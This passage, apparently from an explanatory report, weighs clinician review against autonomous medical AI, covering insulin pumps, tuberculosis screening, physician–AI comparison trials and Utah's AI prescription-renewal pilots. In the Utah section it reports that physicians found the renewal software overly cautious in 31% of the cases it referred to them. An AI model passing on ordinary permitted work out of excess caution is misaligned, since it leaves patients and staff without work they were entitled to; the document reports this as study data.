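Price (2026), in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, reaches a similar conclusion from a legal perspective, writing that placing final responsibility on the physician "poorly reflects the reality of modern medical technology and practice". *Who's really in the loop?*, an article in the *Lancet*, puts more of the blame on institutions. It argues that current governance makes individuals responsible and obscures their organizations' role. Healthcare organizations, rather than developers, decide that a radiologist must read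 100 scans in a shift.

Defenders of clinician review can reply that clinicians know things a developer cannot. The FDA relies on this in its guidance, where it expects professionals to combine a recommendation with other information they have. The endocrinologist may know that the patient has advanced heart failure and would refuse surgery whatever the biopsy found. Clinicians also have a legal and professional duty to the individual patient and can lose their license for neglecting it. A developer usually has a contract with the hospital but no relationship with the patient. If the law removed the clinician's responsibility, patients could lose the only person in the process obliged to put their interests first.

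This is a good argument for giving clinicians the authority to override, but a weaker one for holding them responsible for every error they miss, because knowing a patient well does little to reveal a fault that appears only across thousands of cases. If a sepsis score is too low for everyone on dialysis, the developer can find the error in its data and the hospital can find it by comparing scores with outcomes. A nurse with one dialysis patient probably cannot. But if the score is low because it does not reflect that the patient has just become confused, the nurse at the bedside is most likely to notice.

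Courts and contracts could divide responsibility on that basis. A developer would answer for errors that adequate testing would have found, and a hospital for using a tool without checking it locally or without enough staff to review its output. The clinician would answer for ignoring what was apparent about the patient. Some cases would still be hard. In the thyroid example, the endocrinologist can see the lump and has the skill to judge it, but may not know how often the tool is wrong about such lumps.

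## Should some medical decisions be left to the machine?

In the thyroid example, a physician still makes the final decision, but at levels A3 and A4 of Liu and Liu's scale, software acts before any clinician sees the case. There are three main views on whether medicine should allow this. Some people want a human to approve every consequential act. Others would let machines act alone within tested limits while people supervise the system as a whole. A third group thinks that human review, as hospitals practice it, is largely symbolic and that patients need different safeguards.

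### Approval of every consequential act

In its 2021 guidance on AI, the World Health Organization states that humans should remain in control of medical decisions. The argument is partly ethical, because a patient who is refused a treatment can ask a physician why, object, and perhaps change the physician's mind. It is also about safety, because a reviewer may notice something about the patient that the software cannot take into account.

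The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) applied this argument to prescription renewals, one of the most routine tasks in medicine. In April it asked the state to suspend a pilot in which software from the company Doctronic handles them. According to the board, each refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, look for side effects and new drug interactions, and check that the drug still works. Otherwise a patient may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. Suppose a woman who takes lisinopril for high blood pressure has become pregnant. The drug can seriously harm a fetus, and a physician who asked how she had been would probably learn of the pregnancy and stop the drug.

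But the software could ask the same question, and a busy physician may renew a prescription without talking to the patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the pilot should require access to patients' existing health records, and compares the pilot with the information US clinicians routinely have when they renew a prescription. This comparison is fair because the alternative to the software is ordinary practice, which may fall well short of the reassessment the board describes.

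Brown and Yamoah defend a more limited requirement for diagnostic software in sub-Saharan Africa. They would ban any system whose output is final and unreviewable. Before buying a system, a health ministry or hospital would have to establish that a patient or clinician can stop its output from taking effect until a human has reviewed it. This would give patients and clinicians a right to request review, but would not require a human to approve every case.

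Patients can use that right only if they know that software made the decision. In Tanzania, according to Brown and Yamoah, nobody tells people screened for tuberculosis that a program has read their X-ray. In Ghana, chatbots on mobile phones assess symptoms with no clinician involved, and some patients rely mainly on the chatbot's advice to decide whether to seek care. The paper therefore proposes that, in addition to having the override, patients be told about the software's role in plain words and in their own language. Brown and Yamoah present their principles as hypotheses and call for research on whether overrides are feasible in clinics with few resources.

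Tuberculosis screening is a hard case for requiring human approval of every result. Suppose a screening program X-rays 1,000 people, 20 of whom have the disease. Its software flags 90% of those who have it and clears 70% of those who do not, which is the World Health Organization's minimum standard for a triage test. The software flags 18 of the 20, along with 294 healthy people, most of whom a sputum test would then clear. It also clears 688 people, including two with tuberculosis. To approve every negative result, someone would have to read all 688 X-rays to look for those two. At a site with no one to read X-rays, the requirement would stop the screening, and the other 18 might also go undiagnosed.

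Review on request takes much less work. If 30 of the 688 still had a bad cough and asked for a second opinion, a radiologist in a distant city could read those 30 images. But this would help the two missed patients only if they had asked.

### Acting alone within tested limits

Automated insulin delivery is the clearest case for letting a machine act alone. A typical system adjusts the dose every five minutes, or 288 times a day. If the user had to approve every adjustment and each approval took ten seconds, this would take 48 minutes a day and require 96 responses during an eight-hour night.

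Trials show that patients benefit from automated insulin delivery. In 2019, Sue Brown and colleagues reported a six-month trial with 168 people with type 1 diabetes. Among those with a closed-loop system, the time glucose was in the target range rose from 61% to 71% of the day. The control group, who used a sensor and a pump without the automation, stayed at 59%. After adjustment, the difference was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day. In 2025, Yogish Kudva and colleagues found a similar effect in 319 people with type 2 diabetes who used insulin. Over 13 weeks, time in range rose from 48% to 64% with automation and from 51% to 52% without it.

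Automated delivery also has risks. Beate Karges and colleagues (2025) studied records of nearly 14,000 young people with type 1 diabetes in central Europe. Closed-loop users had fewer comas from low glucose than people whose pumps were not automated. But they had more diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous condition caused by too little insulin: about 1.7 cases per 100 patients a year, compared with 1.0. The study was observational, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

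Insulin dosing suits automation because each adjustment is small, the pump has limits, and a sensor soon shows the effect. Few medical decisions have all these features. People still make the larger choices, since a physician prescribes the system and the user confirms mealtime doses. Someone who favors human approval could accept this because the physician and patient approved the treatment and its limits in advance. The dispute is then about which acts are important enough to need separate approval.

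Some diagnostic software also works without a clinician's review. In 2018, the FDA authorized IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, which examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a specialist reading the images. In the trial that led to its authorization, it detected 87% of patients with the disease and correctly cleared about 91% of those without it. A positive result sends the patient to an eye specialist, who can correct a false alarm.

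### AI alone, physicians alone and both together

Supporters of autonomy can also point to experiments in which AI alone did at least as well as physicians who used it. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. Some physicians saw an analysis by a customized version of OpenAI's GPT-4 before answering, while others answered first and revised their answers after seeing it. Both groups did better than physicians with only ordinary references, but neither did significantly better or worse than the AI alone.

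Three other teams made related comparisons. Ethan Goh and colleagues (2025) asked 92 physicians to decide, with or without GPT-4, how to manage patients described in written cases. Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) gave software and physicians difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, in which they had to request each test before making a diagnosis. Peter Brodeur and colleagues compared OpenAI's o1 models with two experienced physicians on the real records of nearly 80 patients at a Boston emergency department.

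| Study | Task | Physicians alone | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everett and colleagues | Diagnose written cases | 75% | 85% if AI went first, 82% if second | 87% |
| Goh and colleagues | Manage written cases | Comparison group | 6.5 points higher | About the same as physicians with AI |
| Nori and colleagues | Diagnose difficult published cases | 20% | Not tested | 80% |
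| Brodeur and colleagues | Diagnose emergency patients from triage records | About 50% and 55% | Not tested | About two-thirds |

The physicians in the Microsoft study scored only 20% partly because they were generalists working on unusually hard cases without references, search engines or colleagues. On the other hand, GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models would probably score higher alone.

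These results do not show that physicians' involvement makes AI perform worse in general. After physicians in the Everett trial saw the AI's second opinion, their final diagnoses and next steps improved in 36% of cases and got worse in 8%. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes that many participants in such studies had never used an advanced AI system. It also compares the tasks to licensing exams, which test one kind of reasoning rather than the breadth of medical practice.

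In a written case, someone has already interviewed and examined the patient and decided which findings were worth recording. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford showed how much this matters in an experiment with 1,298 members of the British public. AI models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given written medical scenarios directly. People who had to describe the same scenarios to the models in their own words named one less than 35% of the time, no better than a group without the models. Written cases also end with an answer, so they do not show whether the patient took the drug or whether someone would have corrected a wrong diagnosis the next day.

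Breast cancer screening provides stronger evidence because a Swedish trial followed more than 105,000 real patients. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. In the trial, software sent the riskiest scans to two readers and most of the rest to one, which cut the number of readings by 44%. In results published in January 2026, 1.55 women per 1,000 in the AI group had cancers that appeared between screenings, compared with 1.76 in the standard group. The trial supports removing one human reader from most scans, but it did not test removing both.

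### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing whether AI can renew prescriptions without a clinician reviewing each case. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) lists 192 drugs in the Doctronic pilot, for chronic conditions such as hypertension, diabetes and depression. The state has since removed two of them, including flecainide, a heart drug that can cause dangerous heart rhythms. The software is not allowed to start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

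In the pilot's first phase, a physician approves each renewal before it reaches a pharmacist. In the second, the software may send renewals to the pharmacist directly, and the company checks 10% of them. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the program was still in its first phase seven months after it began. The published results therefore show how often physicians agreed with the software, but not what happens when it acts alone. The pilot's term ends in October 2026, and any extension requires a new decision, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

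In the first five months, the software recommended renewal for 72% of requests, and the company's physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician asked for more information instead, a second physician reviewed the case. At least one physician found renewal appropriate for 97% of the recommended renewals. Physicians considered the software overly cautious in 31% of the cases it passed to them.

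The 97% figure is generous because the second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, and might have objected to some of the other 91% too. If the first physician's objections had been random, the second would have agreed with about 9% of them, leaving less than 1% of the renewals in doubt instead of 3%. Some of the objections therefore probably reflected real problems with the case.

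The software's rate of agreement with physicians also has to be compared with how often physicians agree with each other. According to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides, reviewers agreed with the software as often as with each other. The state has since started an independent evaluation, which the program lacked when Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, assessed it. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that she also worried that patients would lose a visit at which they might have received preventive care.

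After about three months, the state knew of no serious safety incidents. In its own analyses, Doctronic rated the risk in the disputed cases as minor to moderate at most. But the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page acknowledges that there was not yet robust evidence of benefit. Most measures of benefit were scheduled for later phases.

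The original agreement let the software advance after 250 renewals in total. The software now needs 250 within each group of medications, as well as the state's approval. This is an improvement, but 250 renewals without a serious error could still be compatible with an error rate of about 1.2%. An audit of one case in ten would then miss most of the errors.

A newer pilot lets software write first prescriptions. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes an app from Nolla Health that prescribes creams and gels for acne in adults. Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the software prescribes alone and a physician reviews the cases daily. After that, physicians review a weekly sample. Before the software can prescribe alone, the state requires it to agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and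 to always stop when a patient should be excluded, for example because of pregnancy. If a severe adverse event occurs, the whole system returns to physician review.

The legal position is unsettled because a state cannot waive federal law. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law technically does not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but that the FDA has signaled it does not plan to intervene.

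### Human review as reassurance

Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Lancet* that human review of medical AI works more as reassurance than as protection. One reason they give is that clinicians lack the conditions they need to question an algorithm's output. The doctors at Cigna who spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each payment request are an extreme example. Clinicians in many poorer countries have very large patient loads, and the article calls oversight that depends on constant human availability in those settings "structurally unrealistic and possibly risk-enhancing".

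Another reason is that AI can spread existing inequalities on a much larger scale, and a single reviewer may be unable to see some of them. Abulibdeh and colleagues are particularly concerned about harms to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. Suppose a program is wrong for 10% of older Black women and 5% of everyone else, and older Black women make up 2% of patients. A physician who reviews 1,000 cases a year will see 20 of these women and can expect two errors among them instead of the one expected at the 5% rate, which is too small a difference to reveal a pattern. A hospital network with 200,000 patients would expect 400 errors instead of 200, which is easy to detect if someone compares that group with the rest.

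Abulibdeh and colleagues propose three changes:

- AI should be one voice in a clinical discussion.
- Communities should govern these systems and have the authority to suspend harmful ones.
- Liability should move from clinicians to the organizations that design and deploy the tools.

A community board with the data and someone to analyze them could act on a pattern that no clinician can see, but it could not correct a wrong dose the same night. Treating AI's output as one opinion among several also takes time, which clinicians lack, according to the article itself.

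The closest test of that idea is a study by Robert Korom and colleagues (2025) of nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi, Kenya. Some clinicians had an AI tool that reviewed their work in the background and interrupted them when it found a possible mistake, but the clinicians still made the decisions. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, although their patients did not report significantly better recovery.

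Calling all human review "symbolic" is an overstatement. The intensive care physicians at Imperial College London stopped 83% of unsafe doses, but the doses were extreme and the physicians had examined the patient first. The criticism applies best to reviewers who have only seconds per case or who see only what the software shows them.

### Evidence that could change minds

People disagree partly because they have different errors in mind. An insulin pump's mistake usually shows up on a working glucose sensor within an hour or two, whereas a wrongly renewed drug may damage a patient's kidneys for months before anyone tests them. Researchers could plant errors in simulated renewals and compare how many are caught by physicians who approve each renewal and by a system of pharmacists and weekly audits. Supporters of physician approval would have reason to give it up for renewals if it caught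 few errors that the other system missed, and supporters of autonomy should want to keep it if it caught many serious errors before they could do harm.

The value of a reviewer also depends on whether the software and the physician make the same mistakes. Suppose the software is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases. If a physician would get 20% of those wrong, review can catch up to 40 errors. If the physician would get 80% wrong because the same chart is misleading, review can catch at most 10. Comparing their independent answers on the same patients would show which percentage is more realistic. Having an AI give the second opinion would not guarantee independence either. When physicians in the Everett trial answered first, the AI's output contained all three of their initial diagnoses in 48% of the sampled cases, compared with 3% when the AI answered first.

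Software can also repeat the same error across patients, as when a faulty rule affects everyone who takes a particular drug. Such errors can do more harm than a tired physician's scattered mistakes, but they are easier to correct everywhere at once. The case for autonomy would be stronger if a health system showed it could find deliberately planted faults of this kind before they affected many patients. Repeated failures to find them would favor having a human review each case, at least if the reviewers did notice the faults.

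Most people would accept more autonomy where harm is easy to undo. Utah's AI office applies this principle by requiring more evidence when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to reverse. An unsuitable acne cream usually causes a rash that clears up, while a missed case of tuberculosis can kill the patient and infect the family. Rates of agreement with physicians do not measure the lasting harm a system does, so researchers would have to follow patients for months. To rule out serious harm in more than one patient in 1,000, they would need to find no such harm in about 3,000 patients.

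Whether someone must be answerable is partly a moral question. In Utah, a licensed physician's name appears on every renewal, even in the phases where that physician may never see the case. The manufacturer of LumineticsCore instead accepts liability for the software's diagnostic errors. People who value accountability because it leads to compensation and safer products could judge both arrangements by what happens after an injury, including how quickly patients are paid and whether the company fixes the fault. Even good results would not persuade someone who believes that a patient is owed a decision by a person who has considered their case.
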